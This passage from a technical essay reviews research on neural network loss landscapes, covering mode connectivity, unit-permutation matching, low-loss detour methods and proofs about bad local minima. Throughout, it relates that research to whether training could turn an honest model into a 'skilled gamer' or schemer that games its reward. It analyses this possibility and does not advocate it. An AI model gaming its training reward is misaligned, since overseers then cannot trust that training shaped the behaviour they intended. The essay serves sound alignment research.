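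Adding a third unit with all its weights at zero leaves the barrier on the straight line at 1 but reduces the lowest barrier to zero. First, u₃ changes from 0 to 1, which has no effect on the output while v₃ is zero. The outgoing weight then moves gradually from the first unit to the third. The first unit no longer affects the output, so its incoming weight can change to match the second unit's, and it can gradually take over the second unit's outgoing weight. The second unit can then replace the third in the same way. The output stays the same throughout. Entezari and colleagues cite a more general theorem by Şimşek and colleagues about networks just wide enough to reach zero loss. The solutions of such a network are isolated points that differ only in the order of their units, and adding one unit to each layer connects them all.

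*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) gives a similar example without spare units, using networks whose layers only multiply by square, invertible matrices. The determinant of such a matrix can't change sign without passing through zero, where the matrix stops being invertible, so the zero-loss solutions fall into pieces that no zero-loss path connects. Swapping two units flips the determinant's sign and moves the network to another piece. Gradient descent can't make that jump, but jumping wouldn't lower the loss, because the swapped network computes the same function.

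That matters for the dispute about training gaming, where the question is whether an honest model can turn into at least one skilled gamer. Every reordered copy of a skilled gamer is just as skilled. If the honest model can reach one copy by a path with no loss barrier, a barrier on the straight line to another copy is irrelevant.

### Can matching remove the barrier?

There are too many orders to try them all. For a modest network with three hidden layers of 512 units each, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸. They developed three ways to find a good one. The first runs the same data through both networks and pairs up units that respond alike. The second compares only the weights. Finding the best match for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so this method matches one layer at a time while holding the others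 fixed, and repeats until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. The third searches for the order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint. It gave slightly better results than the other two but took a great deal of computation.

After matching, the barrier disappeared between separately trained digit classifiers and between wide versions of ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Ainsworth and colleagues describe the ResNet result as the first of its kind. It is much better evidence for the conjecture than that of Entezari and colleagues, who had shown that barriers between separately trained networks look statistically like barriers between shuffled copies of one network. As Ainsworth and colleagues point out, that would also be true if every pair of networks had a barrier between them, however they were reordered. Finding a reordering that removes the barrier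 rules this out for that pair.

However, matching often did not remove the barrier entirely. A barrier remained between CIFAR-10 networks of standard width, and on ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier between two ResNet-50s by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also report failures for networks early in training, VGG networks on handwritten digits, digit classifiers trained at unsuitable learning rates, and ConvNeXt, an image architecture with unusually few ways to reorder its units. They also built a pair of tiny networks for which none of the four possible orders removes the barrier, although SGD would be unlikely to find such a pair.

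Failing to find a good match doesn't prove that a barrier is real, because an untried order of the units might work better. Part of the remaining barrier can also come from the averaging itself. If two matched units have signals with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the averaged signal has variance (1 + ρ)/2. This is less than 1 unless the match is perfect, and the loss of variance can build up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* (2022) rescales the signals to correct for this. Between two ResNet-50s whose units had already been aligned, the correction cut the barrier from 76% to 20%. The rescaled networks are not exactly on the straight line.

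The barrier seems to depend a good deal on width, but not in a simple way. In experiments by Entezari and colleagues, the barrier before any matching first rose with width, peaked at about the size needed to fit the training data, and then fell, though in deeper networks it stayed high at every width they tried. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu study two-layer networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. The barrier that remains after matching doesn't fall steadily with width in these networks either.

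The formal version of the conjecture implies more than the informal statement suggests. It assigns each network A a reordered copy A′ that has no barrier on the line to any typical SGD solution, including A itself. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that straight paths without barriers therefore connect A to A′ and A′ to any other typical solution B. If the conjecture holds in this form, a barrier-free path with a single bend connects A to B in the original parameter space, without relabeling either network. A weaker version, in which the right order for A depends on B, doesn't have this consequence. Successful matches between pairs of networks support only the weaker version.

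Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have further symmetries. Their attention layers multiply a matrix of query weights by a matrix of key weights, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights doesn't change the network's output. Rotations and many other transformations of the two matrices also leave the product unchanged, and reordering units doesn't undo them. The simplest example of this kind of symmetry is the earlier two-weight loss (vw − 1)², which Goodfellow and colleagues used to illustrate barriers between solutions. Both (2, ½) and (½, 2) have zero loss, but at their midpoint the product is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.32. The loss stays at zero along the curve w = 1/v, which joins the two solutions.

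According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), research so far has found that straight-line connections typically fail between raw weights but often appear once symmetries such as reordering and rotation are taken into account. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this work to transformers, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies it to far larger models than the image classifiers above.

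### Networks that solve the task differently

A closer analogy for an honest model and a schemer is two networks that score about equally well in training but get their answers in different ways. Two image classifiers that differ only in the order of their units are too alike to be a good analogy.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared text classifiers made by fine-tuning, or training an already trained model further on a narrower task. They found large barriers between some pairs of classifiers on each of three tasks. The models fell into clusters, with barriers between clusters but not within them. Researchers had generally expected no barriers between fine-tuned models. Vlaar and Frankle, for example, cite work by Neyshabur and colleagues that found none between two image classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained weights.

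The barriers on the line between clusters also marked a difference in how the models generalised. One of the tasks, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On specially written test sentences, models in one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter. Such a model might accept that "the doctor paid the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer paid the doctor". Models in another cluster relied on rules of thumb about syntax. A shuffled order of units is less likely to explain these barriers than those between networks trained from scratch, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights start with their units in the same order.

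Training might still move a model from one cluster to the other, because the barriers are in test loss along straight lines, while SGD follows the training loss and can take a curved path. If the models share their pretrained starting point, at least one other path connects them, going back along one model's training and forward along the other's. The barrier on that path may also be high, since the loss has to rise most of the way back to its value at the start of fine-tuning, but there is no evidence that this is the best path.

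Training may also do little to move a model from one cluster to the other. If both strategies do well on the training data and differ only on unusual sentences, the gradient barely pushes the model toward either one, so it would stay in its cluster with or without a barrier. The same is true of an honest model and one that skillfully games its reward, if both earn equal reward.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) look for a more general link between barriers and behaviour. They argue that two trained networks use dissimilar mechanisms if they aren't linearly connected. They count two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their answers unaffected. A change of background, for example, wouldn't affect a network that recognises cows by their shape, but it would affect one that relies on grass.

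The claim that a barrier indicates different mechanisms can't be right for raw weights, because the two-unit networks A and B have a barrier of 1 between them even though they compute the same function and so ignore exactly the same changes. Once the units are matched, a barrier would be a sign of different mechanisms, but a flat line still wouldn't prove that two networks work alike. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on different mixtures of the same hundred classes, one with 80% of its examples from the first fifty classes and the other with 80% from the rest. After matching the units, they merged the two into a network with lower test loss than either, although its accuracy was not higher.

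Lubana and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to stop a network from relying on a misleading cue, such as the grass. This is more relevant to the blocking argument than the shape of a line, because it concerns what training does. They propose connectivity-based fine-tuning as a way to change a network's mechanism deliberately, and they tested it on several synthetic datasets. But ordinary fine-tuning could fail for several reasons: the network may be in a trap, the cue may still work well enough on the new data that the gradient doesn't reduce reliance on it, or the change may just be slow. To tell these apart, one would have to make reliance on the cue raise the loss, train for much longer, and search for paths to a network that ignores the cue.

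An experiment on training gaming would run into the same problems. Suppose someone interpolates between an honest model and a skilled gamer and finds that reward drops in the middle. The models in the dip may be broken, like the two-unit network that outputs zero everywhere, rather than clumsy gamers. The experimenter would first have to match the two models, then check that those in the dip lose reward because they try to game their training and get caught. Even then, the line passes through only one or a few half-skilled gamers, but the lower bound on the barrier depends on the best half-skilled gamer anywhere in parameter space.

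## Can low-loss detours be found between trained networks?

Even if loss rises along the straight line between two networks, it may stay low along another path. In 2018, two groups independently searched for such paths between image classifiers, and both began by bending the straight line. Draxler and colleagues moved a chain of intermediate networks toward lower loss. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained a curve much as one trains a network.

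### Pulling a chain downhill

The chain method, called the nudged elastic band, starts with a row of networks spaced evenly along the line from A to B, with A and B fixed. If the networks between them followed only gradient descent, those on either side of the hump would move down towards A or B, leaving none in the middle to show how high the loss has to rise along the path. Springs between neighbours would hold the chain together, but weak springs let it thin out where the loss is high, and stiff ones pull it straight across corners.

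The solution is to remove part of the gradient. If τ is the direction of the chain at some network (a vector of length 1), that network moves by

−η(∇L − (∇L·τ)τ)

Each network takes the usual downhill step without its component along the chain, so it can move sideways but not towards the ends. Draxler and colleagues dropped the springs and respaced the chain evenly at every step.

In the two-weight landscape with c = 0.005, the chain starts on the x-axis. After a small nudge, its middle moves out to the circle, and the path barrier falls from 0.98 to zero. In a real network, the noise from random batches is enough to nudge the chain.

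A chain with few networks can miss a spike in the loss between two of them, so Draxler and colleagues also measured the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours. They inserted a new network where the loss was far above the level expected from the losses of the two neighbours. On a typical path for ResNet-20, the highest loss fell by a factor of five in the first four of 14 rounds, and then by another factor of two once they reduced the step size. One search takes about as much computation as training the network once.

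A search can still settle on a poor path. To deal with this, ten networks of each architecture were trained, and some were used as stepping stones. If the path from A to C is bad but those from A to B and from B to C are good, the peak loss on the joined path is the larger of the two paths' peaks. Nine searches from one network to the others therefore give an upper bound on the lowest achievable peak loss for all 45 pairs, and further searches can replace the worst links.

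On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20's training loss averaged 0.016 at the ends of the path and 0.032 at its highest point, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. For the largest DenseNet, another image architecture, the figures were 0.0005 and 0.0026. The gaps were larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. ResNet-56's loss there rose from 0.043 at the ends to 0.298 at the highest point.

Draxler and colleagues conclude that there are "essentially" no barriers. That is reasonable in comparison with an untrained network, but the loss on this path rises to 0.298, which ResNet-56 reached about halfway through training. A path with a much lower barrier may still exist.

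### Training the bend

Garipov and colleagues use a curve with one adjustable network, M, between the fixed ends A and B. The simplest version is a bent line that runs straight from A to M and then straight from M to B. A smoother version, the quadratic Bézier curve, bends towards M without passing through it. Its points are

(1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)M + t²B

as t runs from 0 to 1. To train the curve, they pick a random t, measure the loss of the network at that point on a batch of data, and adjust M to reduce it. On the Bézier curve, M receives 2t(1 − t) times the gradient at the chosen point, so points near the middle move it most. Over many steps, this minimises the average loss along the curve.

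A low average could hide a narrow spike, so they then checked 121 evenly spaced values of t. The table gives the highest training loss they found, which includes a small penalty for large weights:

| Network and data | Ends | Straight line | Bézier curve | Bent line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
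| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

For both VGG-16 networks, the Bézier curve has no loss barrier detectable at this precision. On CIFAR-10, the loss along the curve falls to 0.028, well below its value at either end, so training had stopped before reaching a minimum.

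They also joined two small recurrent language models. Perplexity on test text, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, was about 79 for both models. It reached 616 on the straight line between them and 84 on the curve.

More than one low-loss path can connect the same two networks. The bends of two such paths between a pair of VGG-16 networks were 29.6 apart in parameter space, while the networks were 50 apart. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many separately trained networks.

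Garipov and colleagues give evidence that the networks along a path behave differently and are not all the same network with rescaled weights. Averaging the answers of two different networks usually reduces errors, because they make different mistakes. On one of their curves, averaging the answers of the starting network and a network 40% of the way along did as well as averaging those of the two end networks.

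They also describe a more trivial path. In some networks, shrinking all the weights towards zero in the right proportions makes the network less confident but doesn't change how it ranks the answers. A path that shrinks A's weights to zero and then grows B's from there therefore preserves accuracy everywhere except at zero itself. The loss still rises substantially along the way, so a path can have a loss barrier even when accuracy barely changes.

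### Why low paths might exist

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, attribute these paths to spare capacity. Roughly, they call a network ε-dropout stable if switching off some set of at least half the units in each hidden layer, and rescaling the rest, raises the loss by no more than ε. The full definition also requires this when only the later layers lose units. They prove that any two such networks can be connected by a path along which the loss never exceeds the higher of the two end losses by more than ε.

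The proof constructs the path from two kinds of move. Changing only the last layer's weights in a straight line is safe, because the loss is convex in those weights and so can't rise above the higher end of the line. The other move, as in the earlier three-unit example, is to change the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. With one hidden layer, the path goes like this:

1. Reduce the outgoing weights of half of A's units to zero and rescale the others. The loss rises by at most ε.
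2. Give the idle units the incoming weights of a half-sized version of B. The output doesn't change.
3. Gradually move the outgoing weights from A's half to B's half.
4. Use the units that are now idle to rearrange B's units into their original order, which again leaves the output unchanged.
5. Restore the other half of B by reversing the first step for B.

Step 3 changes only weights, but it averages the two networks' answers, which the straight line between the networks fails to do. If A's half answers 3 and B's half answers 5, the network midway through the step answers 4. In deeper networks, the construction has to clear one layer at a time, starting from the last, so the number of straight segments grows with depth. If the networks also damp out random noise in their hidden layers, ten segments are enough. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized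 Neural Networks* (2019) proves a similar result for deep networks with equally wide hidden layers.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that small digit classifiers trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, were still fairly dropout stable. They also built a path of this type between two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed fairly low along this path but reached 2.34 on the straight line between the two networks.

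If spare capacity is the explanation, larger networks should have lower barriers. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which high barriers between networks with three hidden units disappeared when more units were added. Their own results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, barriers between simple networks fell from about 0.095 for the smallest to 0.016 for a wider one with two layers. On CIFAR-100, barriers for ResNets of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers were about 0.19, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.26, with no clear trend. The search may have failed to find lower paths in some cases, but these results do not support the simple rule that depth removes barriers.

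Spare capacity doesn't guarantee a low-loss path between every pair of solutions either. For any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a dataset on which a two-layer network has two perfect solutions that no zero-barrier path connects. Their proofs that low-loss paths do exist apply to networks with a property that training seems to produce.

### Were the networks really independent?

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, doubt that the 2018 methods reliably connect networks that started from different random weights. The training script that Garipov and colleagues released uses the same random seed unless the user changes it, so two runs begin with identical weights. When Tian and colleagues ran it twice, the layers of the two networks had cosine similarities of 0.45 to 0.98 (1 means the weights point in the same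 direction). With different seeds, the similarities were close to zero, and on one such pair the curve method gave a path whose loss exceeded 1.15.

The original experiments may not have had the same flaw. Garipov and colleagues state that they used different random initialisations and ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow, while the released script uses PyTorch. The failed run is still a reason to trust the method less than the table alone would justify.

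Tian and colleagues also ran the elastic band code four times on ResNet-20 with the code's standard settings. The highest loss along each path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, compared with the published average of 0.032. The published figure may be lower partly because it comes from the best links among ten networks, whereas each rerun was a single search.

Their own method, low-loss path finding, goes from A to B in thousands of small steps. Each step first moves some of the layers a tiny fraction of the way towards B. This shrinks the weights, much as averaging two networks shrinks their signals, so the method rescales the weights to their original variance. It then trains the network briefly until the loss is low again, and rescales once more.

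The order in which the layers are moved matters a great deal. Moving all of them at once works for a small digit classifier but fails for ResNet-18. Starting with the layers nearest the input and adding later ones in stages usually works.

On at least ten pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the training loss along the path stayed at around 0.04 or below. That figure partly reflects the search settings, which stop each round of retraining once the loss is under 0.04. More tuning and computation produced a path that stayed below 0.006. The tests also covered more recent image architectures and pairs trained with different settings. To check that the steps form a continuous path, the loss was measured at 50 points between successive networks for several architectures, and it stayed low.

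Test loss rose along the ResNet-18 path. This doesn't obstruct SGD, which follows the training loss, but it means networks along a detour can perform worse on test data even when their training loss stays low.

Later work has used the method outside image classification. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* applies it to networks that add numbers modulo 97.

That 2026 paper reports that in ten repeats the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%. It conjectures that all low-loss solutions to this task form a single connected region. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) presents evidence from generative models and from contrastive models, which learn to tell matching inputs from non-matching ones.

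There is much less evidence on large language models. Tian and colleagues' largest transformer is a compact image classifier, and the 2026 work on billion-parameter transformers concerns straight lines after matching rather than detours. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. The ResNet-18 search needed the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the training data, about 120 times as many as training one of the networks. A language model that is still far from fitting its training text perfectly may also have less spare capacity.

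However, whether networks were trained independently matters less to the dispute about training gaming than the argument over seeds suggests. An honest model and the training-gaming model it might become belong to the same training run, and networks that share their early training are often easier to connect.

### Paths to a network that training has not reached

All of these methods require both endpoint networks. The elastic band connects A to B, Tian and colleagues' steps move towards B, and Kuditipudi and colleagues' construction copies B's weights into idle units. Training, however, can use only the current network and the slope of the loss around it.

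Suppose A is an honest model and B a skilled gamer with a lower loss. In step 2, the idle units have no effect on the output, so the gradient with respect to their incoming weights is exactly zero and doesn't push training to build a gamer there. If one were already in place, step 3 would lower the loss from the start (as long as the half-sized gamer also has the lower loss), and gradient descent could begin the handover by itself. So the path can exist even though the gradient doesn't push training through step 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues stress that connectivity doesn't imply that local search can find the best solution efficiently.

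Another difference is that most of the searches join networks with similarly low losses, whereas a model that could get more reward by gaming starts at the end with the higher loss. The dropout theorem covers this case. If B has the lower loss, the loss along the path from A never rises more than ε above A's. But the proof requires a loss that is convex in the network's output, and average reward generally isn't.

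Take a task with two steps, where an honest approach to both earns 1, a gaming approach to both earns 1.2, and a mixture earns nothing. A model that games each step independently with probability m earns

(1 − m)² + 1.2m²

which falls to about 0.55 when m is 0.45. Blending two good policies step by step can therefore create a reward valley, although some other path may avoid it.

At least one experiment has traced a path from a worse solution to a better one. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) used the elastic band to join a local minimum to a global one in a network with 136 weights. The loss along the path was flat and slightly bumpy until it dropped sharply near the global minimum. The paper calls such a landscape extremely difficult for gradient descent, since the slope gives almost no guidance until the end. A low path to a better solution can therefore be nearly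 useless to training, though one tiny network can't show how common this is.

A failed search is weak evidence that no path exists. Someone who had tried Tian and colleagues' method on ResNet-18 only with all the layers moving at once might have reported a barrier. The same could happen in a search for a path between an honest model and a skilled gamer.

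## Do neural networks have traps with no way around?

A failed search for a way around proves little, so the evidence for traps has to come mainly from mathematics. The best-known argument against traps is that a large network has so many weights that the loss must fall in some direction.

### The argument from dimension

At a point where the gradient is zero, the loss of a network with n weights has a curvature along each of n perpendicular directions. The point is a strict local minimum if all n curvatures are positive, but if even one is negative, the loss falls in that direction. Suppose each curvature is positive with probability ½, independently of the others. The chance that all are positive is then 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten weights and one in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ for a million. By this estimate, almost none of a large network's zero-gradient points would be minima.

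Coin flips are a poor model, because the curvatures at a point depend on each other and on how high the loss is there. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, worked out both effects for a random surface over N dimensions, where the height at each point is random but nearby points have similar heights. The curvatures at a critical point have an almost rigid spread around their average. In an ordinary large random matrix, it is so hard to push the whole spread above zero that the chance shrinks like e^(−cN²), for some constant c. On the random surface, the whole spread can shift together at much lower cost, and it shifts upwards as the surface gets lower. Their formulas give these typical values:

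| Height of the critical point | Share of directions that lead down |
|---|---|
| Average height of the surface | 50% |
| Halfway from there to a certain threshold | 20% |
| Nine tenths of the way to the threshold | 2% |
| At or below the threshold | 0% |

Across all heights, minima make up about e⁻ᴺ of the critical points. The coin-flip estimate of e^(−0.69N) is not far off overall, but it is badly wrong at low heights, where most critical points are minima.

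Even if only a tiny fraction of critical points are minima, there can be many minima. If a region contains e³ᴺ critical points and a fraction e⁻ᴺ of them are minima, it has e²ᴺ minima. Bray and Dean find that a small enough region almost surely has none, while in a larger one the number grows exponentially with N. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, prove that there are three regimes, depending on how fast the region's volume grows with the dimension. In one, critical points become exponentially rare. In another, the number of critical points below a given height grows or shrinks exponentially depending on the height, whatever their number of downward directions. Only the third regime has layers in which both height and the number of downward directions matter. The ordering in the table therefore doesn't hold for all high-dimensional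 random surfaces.

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested whether the random-surface result holds for small neural networks trained on shrunken images from two standard datasets. They searched for critical points using Newton's method, which can converge to saddle points as well as minima. Critical points with higher error had a larger share of downward directions, as on the random surface. The curvatures did not follow the predicted distribution exactly, and many were close to zero, which suggests plateaus around the critical points.

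That somewhat supports the idea that a zero-gradient point with high loss is usually a saddle. However, the networks were small, and a search only samples the critical points it can reach. Bray and Dean raise a similar concern about computer studies of glassy materials, where the way researchers prepare the system may bias which critical points they find. Sun and colleagues describe an analysis by Choromanska and colleagues that derives a layered landscape for a network model directly, but it relies on a somewhat unrealistic assumption that in effect makes the network linear.

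A more basic problem is that gradient descent doesn't reach critical points at random. Saddle points repel it and minima attract it, so training can nearly always end at a minimum even if minima are extremely rare among critical points. Suppose the loss is a sum of n separate terms, one for each weight, and each term has a deep well, a shallow well and a peak between them. This landscape has 3ⁿ critical points, of which 2ⁿ are minima. For n = 100, only about one critical point in 4 × 10¹⁷ is a minimum, but descent from a random start still ends in one. If each weight is equally likely to fall into either well, descent finds the best minimum about once in 10³⁰ starts. All the other minima are traps, because leaving one requires a weight to climb out of its shallow well, and that climb is just as high with a million weights as with one.

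The weights of a neural network interact, so its landscape needn't look like this, but it can. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) cites earlier work that constructed datasets on which even a single artificial neuron has many bad minima. It also cites a result that, when the dimension is high, a random start is very likely to land in the basin of a bad minimum.

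### Traps that gradient descent falls into

Safran and Shamir's own results come from inputs drawn at random from a normal distribution, not from a contrived dataset. They trained a small network to imitate a fixed target network. Each network adds up the outputs of its ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The target's k units respond to k perpendicular directions. When the trained network has at least k units, it can copy the target exactly and reach zero loss.

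For each combination of sizes, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. This is how often it ended in a bad local minimum:

| Units in the target | Same number in the trained network | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

A training run that stops improving might only have reached a plateau, so Safran and Shamir checked the end points with exact arithmetic. There must be a true minimum very close to an end point if the gradient there is tiny, every curvature is clearly positive, and the curvature can't change too quickly around it. In every verified case, the minimum was less than two millionths from the end point. These minima are strict, so they are traps in the full parameter space.

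Adding dimensions did not reliably help training avoid traps. When the trained and target networks both had 19 units, the trained network had 19 × 19 = 361 weights, and 93.4% of runs ended in a trap. When a network of 20 units was trained to match a target of 18, it had 20 × 18 = 360 weights, and no run ended in a trap. The number of dimensions is almost the same, but the second trained network has two more units than it needs to match its target. Safran and Shamir also prove that the traps remain when both networks are given longer inputs, which can add any number of weights.

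These traps have low loss, though. With 20 units in each network, the average loss in a trap was 0.033, while a network that gives the same answer to every input can't get below about 3.4. Traps like these would keep a model from becoming perfect but would still let it learn most of the task. The zeros in the last column mean only that no run ended in a bad minimum. Bad minima may still exist that descent rarely reaches.

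### Bad minima that are not traps

Other proofs of bad minima cover far more networks and datasets, but many of the minima they construct have a way out. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) covers networks with one output and one hidden layer of at least two ReLU-like units, trained with squared error. If the inputs are all different and no linear function fits the data perfectly, these networks have infinitely many bad local minima, each with the same loss as the best linear fit. Almost every practical dataset meets these conditions.

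For example, let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1, and the right answers 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line through these points is flat, at a height of 2/3. Now take a network with two ReLU units, and choose the weights so that both units are active on all three inputs, the second has an outgoing weight of zero, and the output is always 2/3. After any small enough change to the weights, both units are still active on all three inputs, so the three outputs still lie on a straight line. No straight line fits better than the flat one, so the starting point is a local minimum.

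There is still a way out. The second unit is idle, so its incoming weights can change freely until it responds only to the input 1. The network's output for that input is too low, so raising the unit's outgoing weight now lowers the loss. Along this path the loss stays flat and then falls, so the lowest barrier is zero.

Smooth activation functions (the fixed function that each unit applies) don't prevent bad minima either. According to an older theorem, sigmoid networks with one hidden layer have no bad local minima if the layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. The proof showed that, from any point, an arbitrarily small change to the parameters is enough to let the loss fall all the way to a global minimum. Sun and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a bad local minimum, since the small change may raise the loss slightly.

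Ding, Li and Sun then gave counterexamples in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019). In one, all the hidden units of a sigmoid network have identical incoming weights. The network is wide enough to fit the data perfectly, but its loss at this point is above zero, and no small change to the weights lowers it. They also prove that for a large class of smooth activations, and for networks of any width and depth, some choice of target outputs creates a bad local minimum if there are enough training examples relative to the number of inputs to the network. The targets are chosen to produce the minimum, so the theorem doesn't establish how common such minima are on real data.

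The easiest case to picture is a dead ReLU unit, which outputs zero on every training example. Take one unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, and one training example, whose input and right answer are both 1. The loss is

L = (1 − v·max(0, u))²

Wherever u is negative, the loss is exactly 1, and small changes to u or v don't affect it. Every point in this region is technically a local minimum, but the region is a plateau, not a trap. One can leave it by making v positive, if it isn't already, and then raising u past zero. The loss stays at 1 until u becomes positive, then falls, reaching zero when uv = 1.

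Gradient descent can't take this path, because the gradient is zero all the way to the edge. SGD's noise doesn't help, since it comes from differences between the gradients of different examples, and here every example's gradient is zero. A network with many units can usually keep learning with the ones that are still active. In a deep network, changes to earlier layers can also alter a dead unit's inputs and make it active again.

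### Networks wide enough to have no traps

Bad local minima are so common that theorists have turned to a property that excludes the harmless ones. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) defines a spurious valley as a connected region where the loss is at most some value c, with no global minimum inside and no way out without going above c. If a landscape has no spurious valleys, every point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises, so there are no traps.

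They prove that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden units as training examples. The activation can be any continuous function, and the loss any convex function of the output. If the outputs of N hidden units on N examples are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the network can produce any N answers by changing only its outgoing weights. The loss is convex in those weights, so it can fall to its lowest possible value without rising along the way. If some units duplicate each other, moves that leave the loss unchanged, like the one in the three-example network, can first make them different. The minimum constructed by Ding, Li and Sun is therefore not a trap in a sigmoid network this wide.

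The same paper proves the opposite for networks that are not wide enough for their data. For any width, some data distribution creates arbitrarily bad spurious valleys, provided the network has ReLU or sigmoid units and at least two inputs. These valleys have positive volume, so a random start can land in one. The results are compatible because the bad distribution depends on the width and must include more distinct examples than the network has hidden units.

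Venturi and colleagues have a more encouraging result for random starts on ordinary data. For ReLU-like networks with one hidden layer, one output and squared error, a path along which the loss never rises very probably leads from the start to a loss close to the best that any function could achieve. Each doubling of the width roughly halves the remaining gap. Traps may still exist, but mostly at low loss, much like those that Safran and Shamir found.

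Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, extends the guarantee to deep networks. It applies to fully connected networks with leaky ReLU units, which have a small positive slope where a ReLU is flat. With N distinct training examples and a convex loss:

- If one hidden layer has at least N units and the layers after it get steadily narrower, there are no bad valleys.
- If the first hidden layer has at least 2N units and the later layers get steadily narrower, the set of all networks with loss at most c is connected, for every c.

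Under the second condition, any two networks can be joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses. Roughly, this works because N units can keep the network's outputs fixed while the others change. For ordinary ReLU units, Nguyen's proof requires at least N units in every hidden layer for the first conclusion and at least 2N for the second.

### How real training falls outside the theorems

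Nguyen's conditions require very wide layers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so meeting the second condition means having 100,000 units in the first hidden layer. Large language models train on trillions of words, and their layers are far narrower than the condition would require. Nguyen also says the results don't directly apply to the convolutional image classifiers in Draxler's and Garipov's experiments.

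The width condition can't be dropped. Sun and colleagues report that n − 1 hidden units are not always enough for n examples, because some choices of answers and activation give the network a bad strict minimum. This is a worst case. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, the number of possible inputs is unlimited, so no finite network meets the condition, yet two extra units kept every run out of the traps. A network that the theorems don't cover may or may not have traps.

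Weight decay can create a trap even where a theorem rules one out. Nguyen's paths change weights freely as long as the network's output stays the same, but weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, so those moves are no longer free. The effect is easiest to see in a linear network. Venturi and colleagues prove that linear networks of any depth and width have no spurious valleys under squared error. Take the loss (1 − uvw)², for three weights multiplied in a row. The origin is a saddle point, and the loss falls from there if all three weights grow together. Now add weight decay:

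L = (1 − uvw)² + λ(u² + v² + w²)

The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the origin and the benefit only with its cube, so the penalty is larger when the weights are small enough. The origin is therefore a strict local minimum for every positive λ. At λ = 0.01 the loss there is 1, while the best solution has a loss of about 0.03, so the origin is a trap. It is only about one millionth deep, and a little noise would carry training out of it. With ten weights in a row and the same λ, the depth is about 0.025.

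Penalties can also remove bad minima. Sun and colleagues describe a theorem about binary classification for networks that can classify all the training data correctly. Adding one exponential unit, with a penalty on its outgoing weight, makes every local minimum of the new loss a global minimum.

The theorems also assume a loss that doesn't change. Developers may add data, replace a grader or adjust the reward during training, and the new loss may rise along a path where the old one never did. New data can also break the width condition. Under the theorem of Venturi and colleagues, a hidden layer of 1,000 units is wide enough for 1,000 examples but not for 1,001. A change can also free a stuck model, since a trap under the old loss may not be one under the new loss. Like the dropout theorem, these theorems need convexity, so they don't directly cover reinforcement learning even when the reward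 is fixed.

### What follows from the number of dimensions

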